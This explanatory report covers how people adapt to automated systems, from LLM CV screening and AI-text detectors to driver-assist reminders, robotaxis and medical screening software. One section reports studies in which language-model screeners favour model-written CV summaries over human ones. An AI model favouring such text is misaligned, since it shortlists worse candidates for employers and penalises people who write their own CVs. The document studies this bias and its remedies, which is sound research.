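How much wording matters depends on the model. Castleman and colleagues built pairs of CVs and made one candidate in each pair clearly better qualified, either by removing required qualifications from the other CV or by adding preferred ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and larger, newer models generally did better than small ones. But when two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of declining to choose. Careful phrasing may therefore add little for a strong applicant but could decide a close contest.

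Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested how the presentation of a CV affects the score a language model gives it. They invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five ways: as bullet points, as paragraphs, with repetitive padding, with AI-polished prose, and with the kind of garbling that happens when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Six small, openly available language models then scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared candidates' scores in pairs.

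Changing the presentation changed the result for between 29% and 46% of pairs, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but its ranking changed in 30% of comparisons. These figures count any change, including one that corrects a mistake, and a fifth of the pairs had equally qualified candidates. The researchers changed both CVs in a pair in the same way, so the study doesn't measure what one applicant would gain if only they rewrote their CV. But the results suggest that much of the advice about writing for screening software is unreliable, at least for models like these.

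### Do language models prefer text written by language models?

Many applicants now have a chatbot write or polish their CV, and there is evidence that this helps when another language model reads it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots were common and had various models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

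After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing, the researchers found that the five larger models chose their own summaries more often than human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. The gap of 82 points was for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Better writing may still explain some of the gap, because statistical adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good. But three of the models also favoured their own summaries when human raters had preferred the person's version. The preference remained, but was usually weaker, when the models had only polished a person's summary.

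To estimate how this could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues had models shortlist four CVs from pools of ten, in which five had summaries written by humans and five had summaries written by the model itself. Depending on the occupation, CVs with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage, because each candidate appeared twice, once with each kind of summary, and real applicants rarely compete against an otherwise identical CV.

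Other evidence suggests that applicants don't need to find out which model an employer uses. Even in Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Because the same five models had written the model-written descriptions, Żatuchin could check whether a model favoured its own text more than the quality of the text and the model's general preference for machine prose would predict.

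The estimated bonus for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no bonus. The models' shared preference for AI-written text was far larger. Every model favoured GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also suggests that models favour their own output less than it appears. It repeated four well-known studies of this bias and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to evaluators being uncertain.

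The models in Xu's and Laurito's experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may not show the same preference. If they do, online shops as well as applicants have a reason to write for AI readers. A shop whose customers use an AI assistant to choose products would do better with a description that the assistant tends to choose, even if people find it less appealing, and the same description would probably work for most assistants. These experiments show the incentive, but not how many sellers have acted on it. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI, as well as a university.

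A screening model that favours machine-written prose is misaligned with an employer who wants the best candidate. This would be hard to notice if every applicant used a chatbot, because the preference would no longer separate one applicant from another and an audit of the employer's records would find nothing wrong. While only some applicants use one, people who write their own CVs lose places because of the preference.

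Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore who or what had written the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61, and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 79 to 30. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced the gaps further, to 30 and 23. But one of those small models, Llama 3.2 3B, ranked the stronger candidate higher only 55% of the time in Chen and Xiao's test. Voting may therefore make selection fairer to human prose but worse at finding qualified people, because weaker models can outvote a better one.

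### Plainer prose for AI detectors

Students often face the opposite incentive. Many schools and universities use detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, and some students make their own prose plainer to avoid a false accusation. In GovTech's *I Dumbed Down My Essay to Avoid Appearance of AI*, a school student describes running his own essay through a detector, getting a score of 38% AI, and swapping words for simpler ones. A parent writing for Techdirt (2026) describes a child who spent an afternoon testing sentences one at a time. The score fell from 18% to zero when the child replaced "devoid" with "without".

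The fear behind such stories is common. In a YouGov poll of 2,373 UK students, reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026), 52% named being wrongly accused of cheating as a cause of stress. Among those who used AI, 75% reported significant stress about detectors wrongly flagging their work. Studiosity, which paid for the poll, sells support to students. Professional writers have similar worries. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Johnston reports that some say editors have falsely accused them based on a detector's result. But no survey seems to have measured how many people change their prose for this reason.

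In a small experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. The warned writers' texts didn't differ measurably from the others in vocabulary, sentence structure or the amount copied from the chatbot. Judges who had to say which of two texts a human had written chose the warned writer's 54% of the time, slightly above chance. However, all 1,999 judgements concerned the same 41 texts, so a few unusual texts could have produced the difference. Writers faced no penalty for being flagged, and nearly all had pasted in the chatbot's words. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a student would behave if she had written every word herself and could be punished.

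Whether such a student is right to worry depends on the detector. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of published research. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate modern chatbots, so their true false-positive rate on such texts is probably below about 1%. Among 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the researchers had presumably used AI, so nobody knows how many of these flags were mistakes.

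Openly available detectors vary much more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic texts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest methods. The texts came from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of the researchers, and the detectors ran on their standard settings, which may not suit academic prose.

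The company's records also contained a professionally edited version of each text. Editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A student who doesn't know which detector her university uses therefore can't know whether editing her English will make a false positive more or less likely.

The popular advice to avoid long or learned words has some support. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher detector scores. However, their sample mixed human abstracts with AI rewrites of them, so the result may only show that AI uses such words more. The older abstracts were full of academic vocabulary, and neither commercial detector flagged any of them. Students who replace "devoid" with "without" may be adapting to a fault that only some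 detectors have.

Even a low error rate could justify some caution. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and a student hands in 40 during a degree. If the errors are independent, she has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. But the flags would probably cluster on people whose style resembles a model's. An earlier study, summarised in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), found that detectors flagged over 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers and under 10% of essays by native speakers.

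Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for a similar disparity in about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector they used flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. This small gap remained when they cut all the posts to the same length. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise a much older model, so current detectors may behave differently.

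Students who accept help with their wording run a larger risk of being flagged. When Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. The instructions let the model do more than correct grammar, and some universities would forbid such help. At a university that allows it, though, a flag doesn't show whether a student broke the rules, because the university wants to know who did the thinking and the detector responds to who or what chose the words.

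Students who simplify their own prose also make the detector look more accurate. When a student tests and rewrites an essay until the score reaches zero, the university never records a false positive or receives the complaint that might have followed. To measure how often its detector wrongly flags students' work, a university would have to run it on drafts written before the students had thought about detection.

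### Substitute words under moderation

Social media users change individual words for a similar reason. Platforms use software to find and remove posts that break their rules, but words in abusive or dangerous posts also appear in harmless ones. According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), some users worry that the video platform TikTok will suppress posts containing words such as "lesbian" or "dead", whatever the post is about. They respell or replace these words, a practice often called algospeak.

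Where the software does misread harmless posts, using substitute words is compensation, because it lets people talk about a bereavement or their identity without losing the post. Where the platform doesn't penalise the original word, the user has adapted to a limit that doesn't exist. They have little chance of finding out, since a post can do badly for many reasons and platforms rarely explain them. Some people also use substitutes so that only certain readers will understand, and others use them to get round rules that are working as intended. The number of substitute words therefore doesn't show how many mistakes the software makes.

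Algospeak terms could outlast the moderation that prompted them. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, links algospeak to the wider study of how languages vary and change, but that link alone doesn't show that people use the words offline. Showing that would require dated recordings of conversation, or writing such as school essays, that no software was checking and in which the substitutes appear after they became common online.

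## Observation of roads, pavements and homes

A car responds to its driver within seconds, many times a day, whereas job applicants rarely learn how software judged them. Researchers have fitted cars with cameras to watch drivers learn from the car's responses over several weeks. Other researchers have filmed people in the street who never chose to deal with an automated machine.

### What a partly automated car requires

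Partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist, steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed to keep a distance from the vehicle in front. These systems can't handle many common situations, so the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over at once.

In the versions that researchers studied, the car checked whether the driver was involved by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. It could therefore register a driver who rested a hand lightly on the wheel as absent, and one who read a phone while nudging the wheel with a knee as attentive.

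The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research body, has worked with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study drivers' reactions. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people, none of whom had used partial automation before, as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. When the sensor detected too little force on the steering wheel, the car showed an icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, it added warning tones, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Nudging the wheel or clicking one of its scroll buttons stopped the sequence.

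Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders and stopped 98% of them at the first stage. From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Counting only the escalated reminders would make behaviour appear to have improved by 64%.

In the video, however, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel around first-stage reminders was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time they spent on things like eating or using a phone rose by 9 points, and they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They also glanced down or over their shoulders more but looked at the car's central screen less, so the time they spent watching the road may have changed little.

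The reminders are meant to keep drivers attentive, but they reward turning force, which is a small case of misalignment. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that people who learn that attention means nudging the wheel will nudge it. But in about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel and nudged it to compensate for a sensor that hadn't detected the hand.

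Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, so they can't say how attentive people were over whole trips. One driver also accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### Three groups of Volvo drivers

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) compared driving with and without Pilot Assist. They lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks each and analysed about 8,620 miles of driving on limited-access highways. The cars received two software updates during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on distractions involving the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

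| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before both updates) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (between the updates) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (after both updates) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B seem to have been careful with Pilot Assist at first and then relaxed, while group C was distracted from the start. But groups A and B hardly used the system. Group B's figure of 24.7% for the last two weeks comes from about 36 minutes of driving by the whole group, and the rise in group A was not statistically significant.

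Group C's behaviour is hard to explain because several things changed at once. The researchers recruited people who drove more on highways, and their training put more emphasis on the benefits of automation. These drivers also had the newest software.

Coding the video was difficult too. IIHS found errors in its data after publishing *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which covered the first ten Volvo drivers, according to a correction at the top of the article. The researchers recoded all the Volvo footage and dropped a second car model from the analysis. The main finding held, and the estimated increase in disengagement rose from more than twofold to more than threefold.

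Small differences in the design of partial automation may affect what drivers learn. Some systems switch off when the driver tries to steer along with them, and others allow it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. If switching off teaches drivers to keep their hands off the wheel, they may do so even when they need to steer.

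### Where drivers switch it on

Drivers also choose which roads to use automation on. If they use a system such as Autopilot mostly on easy roads, it can look safer than it is. Developers in METR's study biased a measurement in a similar way by withholding certain tasks.

From 2018, Tesla published the average distance its cars travelled between crashes, with separate figures for driving with Autopilot on and for driving with only "active safety" features, such as automatic emergency braking. Over the 11 quarters to March 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, worked out how much of this difference came from the choice of road.

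Tesla hadn't said where its cars were driving, so Goodall used an MIT study of 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. He treated roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour as freeways. These roads made up 93% of the distance driven with Autopilot and 30% of the distance driven without it. He also used a national study that had recorded about 3,500 drivers, in which 28% of the distance was on freeways. Crashes of roughly the kind Tesla counts were 2.01 times as common per mile on other roads as on freeways in that study.

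The figures for the first quarter of 2021 show how the adjustment works. Autopilot's reported rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Let F be its rate on freeways, and assume that the rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high. Then

0.93 × F + 0.07 × 2.01 × F = 23.9

This makes F about 22.3, and the rate on other roads about 44.9. If Autopilot had covered the national mix of roads, its overall rate would have been

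0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same adjustment barely changes the rate without Autopilot, because those miles were already close to the national mix.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average. If each age group crashes at its national rate, drivers with the age mix of Tesla owners would crash 0.92 times as often as average, and drivers with the age mix of all licensed drivers 1.02 times as often. Adjusting for this difference raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11% (1.02 ÷ 0.92).

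| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | With Autopilot | Active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Tesla | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Adjusted for type of road | 38.6 | 49.5 |
| Adjusted for road and age | about 43 | about 55 |

Over all 11 quarters, adjusting for the type of road reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot had the higher crash rate. By Goodall's figures, a system that had no effect on safety would still have appeared to prevent 37% of crashes, because people used it on safer roads. The age adjustment raises both rates equally, so it doesn't affect this comparison. It would matter for comparing Teslas with other cars, but Goodall thought Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear to allow that.

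The remaining 10% is uncertain. Goodall had to assume that the national ratio of 2.01 also applied to Teslas, and the MIT data came largely from around Boston. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within the previous five seconds, but that may not remove the bias. The company has since changed its categories and revised its old reports (Goodall, 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*), so the calculation applies only to the original figures.

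Combining data from different roads can also hide a benefit. The insurance claims studied by IIHS's sister organisation don't show the type of road or whether the automation was on. An improvement on fast roads could go unnoticed among the many claims for low-speed bumps, although IIHS has found little evidence of such a benefit in other data either.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faces a similar problem when it compares its cars with human drivers. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, have published crash rates for human drivers in several cities, with separate figures for freeways and surface streets. Researchers can use these to compare Waymo's cars with people driving on the same kind of road.

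### Making way for a hesitant car

People outside an automated car also adapt to it. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes how Barry Brown, a researcher in human–computer interaction, and two colleagues studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In one video, a family of four wants to cross a residential street where there is no crossing. A driverless car slows down, and the parents wave it on. Instead, it stops beside them for 11 seconds. It then sets off just as they start to cross, and they jump back onto the pavement.

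The parents gave up their turn to compensate for the car's hesitation, but the car didn't respond. Brown (2024) explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users combine small movements to make and accept offers or to show urgency. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain may make such an offer unintentionally.

Brown has since filmed driverless cars in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes them stopping at four-way junctions and waiting a long time before they go. Sometimes they move off at the same moment as another car, then stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, thinks a vehicle should detect when people are making space for it and use the gap quickly, because otherwise people give up their time and nobody benefits.

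These videos are good evidence of how a misunderstanding develops, but not of how often one happens, because car enthusiasts filmed the YouTube clips and chose which ones to upload. The cars in the clips are also several years old now.

In 2022, Wen, Cui and Jian analysed recordings made by Waymo's cars and found that human drivers left shorter time gaps and kept steadier speeds behind these cars than behind cars driven by people. The drivers may have trusted the automated cars more, but a car that drives smoothly also makes it easier for the driver behind to do the same, even if that driver hasn't noticed that it is automated.

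Some drivers don't anticipate what an automated car will do. In an earlier study, Goodall found that other vehicles rear-ended automated cars five times as often as they did human-driven cars. Much of this difference could be due to the automated cars doing more of their driving in cities.

### Taking advantage of a cautious one

People may also exploit a car's caution, stepping in front of it to save time because they expect it to brake. This is strategic behaviour, unlike waving a car through when it was their turn to go, which loses them time. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece from Changing Lanes, argues that such behaviour will spread as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers learn that a driverless taxi will yield even when it has right of way. It mentions early cases in Phoenix but argues mainly from incentives.

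An experiment makes the two kinds of behaviour easier to separate because the researchers can decide who has the right of way. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) used data from 50 people who drove through junctions in a virtual-reality simulator. The drivers met an automated car that always yielded, one that never did, or one that copied how human drivers negotiate.

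In the trials where the automated car had the right of way, people went first 72% of the time when it always yielded, but only 45% of the time when it behaved like a human driver. (These percentages are calculated from the trial counts in the paper.) A car that stops at a junction signals that others can go, so the difference doesn't prove that people were bullying it. Some people also held back even when they had the right of way, and the yielding car went first in 19% of those trials.

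In one scenario, people accelerated as the car that never yielded crossed in front of them, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way in time. They braked for the other two cars. Nobody in a simulator risks an injury or a repair bill, so drivers on real roads may be more careful.

Waymo's cars have also become more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. One resident's friend described a Waymo that slowed at a junction without fully stopping. This assertiveness might reduce traffic delays and give people less opportunity to take advantage of the cars. It could also endanger anyone who still expects a driverless car always to give way.

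That belief was unsafe even before this change. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises an article by Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post, who recorded more than a dozen cases of Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crossing near his home. His recordings show that Waymos didn't always stop, though one person's evidence can't establish how common this was.

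Perhaps most encounters require no adjustment. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed US residents who had come across driverless cars on public roads. They found that changes in people's behaviour, trust and mood were linked to what the car did, such as getting stuck. The title, a quotation, suggests that at least one person found the experience unremarkable.

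### Delivery robots and robot vacuums

Delivery robots on pavements are slower and less dangerous than cars, and people help them more directly. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) uses video to study the "accommodation work" of people in the street. The University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver* describes people moving aside or slowing down to stay behind a robot. It also describes a window cleaner who stopped working to let a robot pass, then tapped it with his foot when it slowed down.

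None of these people had to be customers of the delivery company. Its records may show that a parcel arrived, but not that a window cleaner stopped work to help, so the robot looks more capable than it is on its own. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research in which passers-by in Tallinn freed robots stuck in snow. That research suggested that the robots' cuteness encourages people to help. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) mentions the ethical objection that members of the public who help are giving a company free labour.

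Stepping aside for a few seconds takes little effort for most people, and many may enjoy helping. But *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* points out that a robot can become an obstacle for people with mobility disabilities. A wheelchair user on a narrow pavement may have no room to make way, so the robot's success with other pedestrians doesn't show that she can get past it.

Researchers can't simply repeat these encounters under different conditions. Cheon and Shin (2026) point out in *Hello, I’m Delivering. Let Me Pass By* that commercial robots follow changing routes that researchers don't control, so the two walked alongside the robots. This method captures the variety of the street but means that an observer is present.

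At home, the person who makes the effort usually gets the benefit as well. Owners of robot vacuums move chairs and pick up cables so that the machine won't get stuck, a domestic version of what Floridi calls enveloping. Ja-Young Sung and colleagues interviewed 30 Roomba owners for a 2007 paper and found that people put effort into fitting the robot into their homes and got more pleasure from cleaning. Someone who tidies the floor every evening for a robot is compensating for its limits, but may also like having a tidy floor. The robot saves the time its owner used to spend vacuuming, minus any extra time spent preparing the room. However, one member of a household may do the preparing while another enjoys the free time.

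### Should pedestrians learn to be predictable?

In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that the public should do some of the adapting to driverless cars. He was on the board of Drive.ai, which was about to start a driverless van service in Texas. Critics of driverless cars had worried about situations that were new to the software, such as a person crossing the road on a pogo stick. Ng told The Verge that companies should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate, instead of building AI to deal with pogo sticks.

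The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected on his blog to asking people to be predictable around driverless cars. The industry had promised that the cars would eliminate road deaths, he wrote, but now it seemed that they would do so only if everyone else changed their behaviour. He argued that if everyone's behaviour could be changed, we could do that today and save the same lives without the new cars. The year before, Brooks had described how pedestrians and drivers on residential streets already negotiate with glances and small movements. People would have to give up some of this to be predictable.

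Ng's point was reasonable, because road safety has always depended on people following rules, and a pedestrian who behaves predictably is safer around human drivers too. People also accept having to keep off railway tracks without considering trains a failure. Brooks's objection applies more strongly to cars meant to drive anywhere than to a small service on fixed routes, where local people can learn what to expect.

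The disagreement depends largely on whether the request goes beyond what the law and good manners already require. Later observations suggest it would have to. The family in Brown's video were being considerate when they waved the car on, and Fowler was using a marked crossing. They would have had to learn how the particular car worked, rather than better manners, and a software update could have made that knowledge out of date.

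Pedestrians also shouldn't have to adapt to driverless taxis, since they get little from someone else's ride. Small children can't be expected to learn how a driverless car behaves, and some disabled people can't change how they move.

Driverless taxis have spread much further since Apple bought Drive.ai in 2019. Broaddus and colleagues cite a figure of 400,000 Waymo trips a week in six metropolitan areas. Waymo has done some of the adapting itself, by making its cars drive more like the people around them. Pelikan proposes that vehicles should recognise when someone is making room for them, which would take this adaptation further. But where people have learned to be wary of the cars, the safety record still reflects the behaviour of both the cars and the people.

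### What observation can show about cause

A video can give strong evidence about the cause of a single event. The parents waved before the car stopped and jumped back when it moved, so there is little doubt that they were reacting to the car. It is much harder to tell why behaviour changes over a month.

The Tesla study followed the same drivers throughout, so differences between people can't explain the trend. But the drivers were getting used to the car as well as to Autopilot, and perhaps to the cameras. Learning how the reminders work would explain why drivers came to take their hands off the wheel sooner after each one, but getting used to a new car wouldn't obviously explain it.

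Drivers in the Volvo study decided when to turn Pilot Assist on, so the results have another possible explanation. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may switch the system on first, which would make distraction more common with Pilot Assist even if the system caused none of it. Group B's figures fit this explanation fairly well. These drivers' distraction rose sharply with Pilot Assist and fell in manual driving, while their overall distraction, weighted by hours driven, went from about 12% to 11%. However, there was too little driving in the last two weeks to tell whether the explanation is correct. Randomly assigning the days on which drivers could use the system would help answer the question.

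Goodall's adjustment is similarly limited because it can correct only for measured differences. If people avoid using Autopilot in heavy rain, for example, adjusting for road type won't remove the resulting bias.

Software updates offer a better opportunity. A manufacturer could send a new reminder system to a random half of its cars a month before the rest, then compare the two groups' attention over whole trips. It would need to measure attention with a separate device, such as a camera that tracks drivers' eyes, rather than the sensor they had learned to satisfy.

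Researchers could film the same stretch of pavement before a robot delivery service starts, while it is running, and after it ends. They could compare this footage with footage from the same period of a similar street that never had robots. The footage from after the service ends would show whether people still leave room for robots.

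## Case studies of clinics, offices and software teams

Stepping aside for a robot takes a pedestrian a few seconds, but workers may have to rearrange a whole job around an automated system. Researchers who study one workplace closely can often see who makes these changes.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, which can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. When Google tried out its screening software in Thailand, the country had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), getting a result this way could take up to ten weeks, while the software could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

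*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the nurses worked before they had the system. Most felt able to tell whether a photograph was abnormal, but not how severe the damage was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches, and some nurses sent worrying ones by instant message, hoping for a quicker reply. The team visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch the screenings and interview the nurses, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

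Google had trained the software on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain standard. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected images. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said that people had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

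Retaking a photograph counts as compensation if a specialist could have read the first one. An experienced specialist can allow for a dim room, but the nurses now needed pictures that the software would accept. Theoversight standard was strict because a dark patch can hide disease, and a mistaken all-clear could lead to someone losing their sight. But accuracy figures for such software usually cover only the images it grades, so a stricter standard can improve the reported accuracy while sending more people on unnecessary journeys. The error rate of the invented speech recogniser had the same problem, because it didn't include the effort of switching dialect.

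After seeing this, the researchers changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient whose image was rejected. This spared some patients a journey but gave more work to specialists, whose shortage was the reason for trying the software.

The software also let nurses identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Some nurses had complained to Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings, and hoped its results would support those readings. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the new tool.

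### Rejected images after the first clinics

All this happened between 2018 and 2020, and the software has since been used much more widely. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at nine primary care sites in Thailand, where the software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists who checked the images caught 84.8%. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, some because their images could not be graded. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Retinal Physician, 2026) puts the share of images that the software rejected in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

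The best evidence on rejected images comes from India, where the software had screened more than 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Google, had eye specialists grade a random sample of 4,537 images. The software had rejected 947 of the images (20.9%), while the specialists found only 596 (13.1%) ungradable. So at least 351 of the rejected images, or 37%, were good enough for a specialist to grade.

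The software caught 97.0% of severe cases among the images it could grade, and every severe case in the sample led to a referral. However, older patients were more likely to need repeat photographs, because the software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Older eyes are harder to photograph, and the specialists also found more of these images ungradable, so the software wasn't responsible for the whole difference. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them failed, used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. If that failed too, the patient needed a referral.

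Designers partly decide how many images their software rejects. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) compared two other products on 1,716 patients. IDx-DR gave no result for 25.5% of the patients because it couldn't analyse their images. RetCAD advised leaving out one or both eyes of 7% of patients because of image quality, but still gave a score for them. A clinic using RetCAD can decide what to do about a doubtful image, but it also has to decide how far to trust the score.

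In *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, Google writes that designers should fit AI around people, "not the other way around". It also reports that adding AI to a clinic sometimes led to unexpected changes, such as better patient scheduling. Adapting a clinic to software can therefore bring improvements unrelated to the software's faults.

### Doctors who narrate their examinations

An AI scribe drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. If the doctor presses a patient's abdomen and silently notices that it is soft, the scribe can't record the finding. Doctors who use scribes may therefore say such findings aloud during the examination.

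Saying findings aloud is easy, and some patients may like to hear them. Others may be alarmed by a technical phrase that the doctor would normally have typed afterwards. A doctor may also keep a worrying suspicion to herself until she can explain it properly, in which case she still has to add it to the notes by hand.

Time savings from AI scribes are modest so far. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors in California. Doctors offered a scribe called Nabla spent about 10% less time on each note than a control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no clear difference. Doctors in both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

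Measurements of the time doctors spend on notes don't include the time they spend describing their findings aloud for an AI scribe. Suppose a scribe saves a doctor 30 seconds of typing per visit, but she spends an extra 20 seconds narrating. The computer's records will show a saving of 30 seconds, though the true saving is 10. If she narrates while her hands are busy, it may take no extra time. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to time whole consultations as well as note-writing, and ask patients what they thought of the commentary.

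### Why workarounds go unreported

Staff can compensate for a fault for years without anyone correcting its cause. A well-known explanation comes from a hospital study unrelated to AI. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, 2003) describes how 26 nurses at nine hospitals responded to everyday problems, such as missing supplies or broken equipment.

Tucker and Edmondson distinguished two responses to problems at work. In first-order problem solving, a nurse does what is needed to continue caring for the patient. If the ward runs out of clean sheets, for example, she fetches some from another ward. In second-order problem solving, she also tries to stop the problem from happening again, perhaps by telling the person in charge of the laundry. The nurses rarely took this second step.

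The nurses had understandable reasons for not reporting problems. Reporting took time away from patients and mostly benefited other people on other days. Hospitals also valued nurses who could cope by themselves, and kept staffing so tight that nurses had little time to look into causes. A manager might see a ward running smoothly and conclude that nothing was wrong, while the ward that lost its sheets might run short itself.

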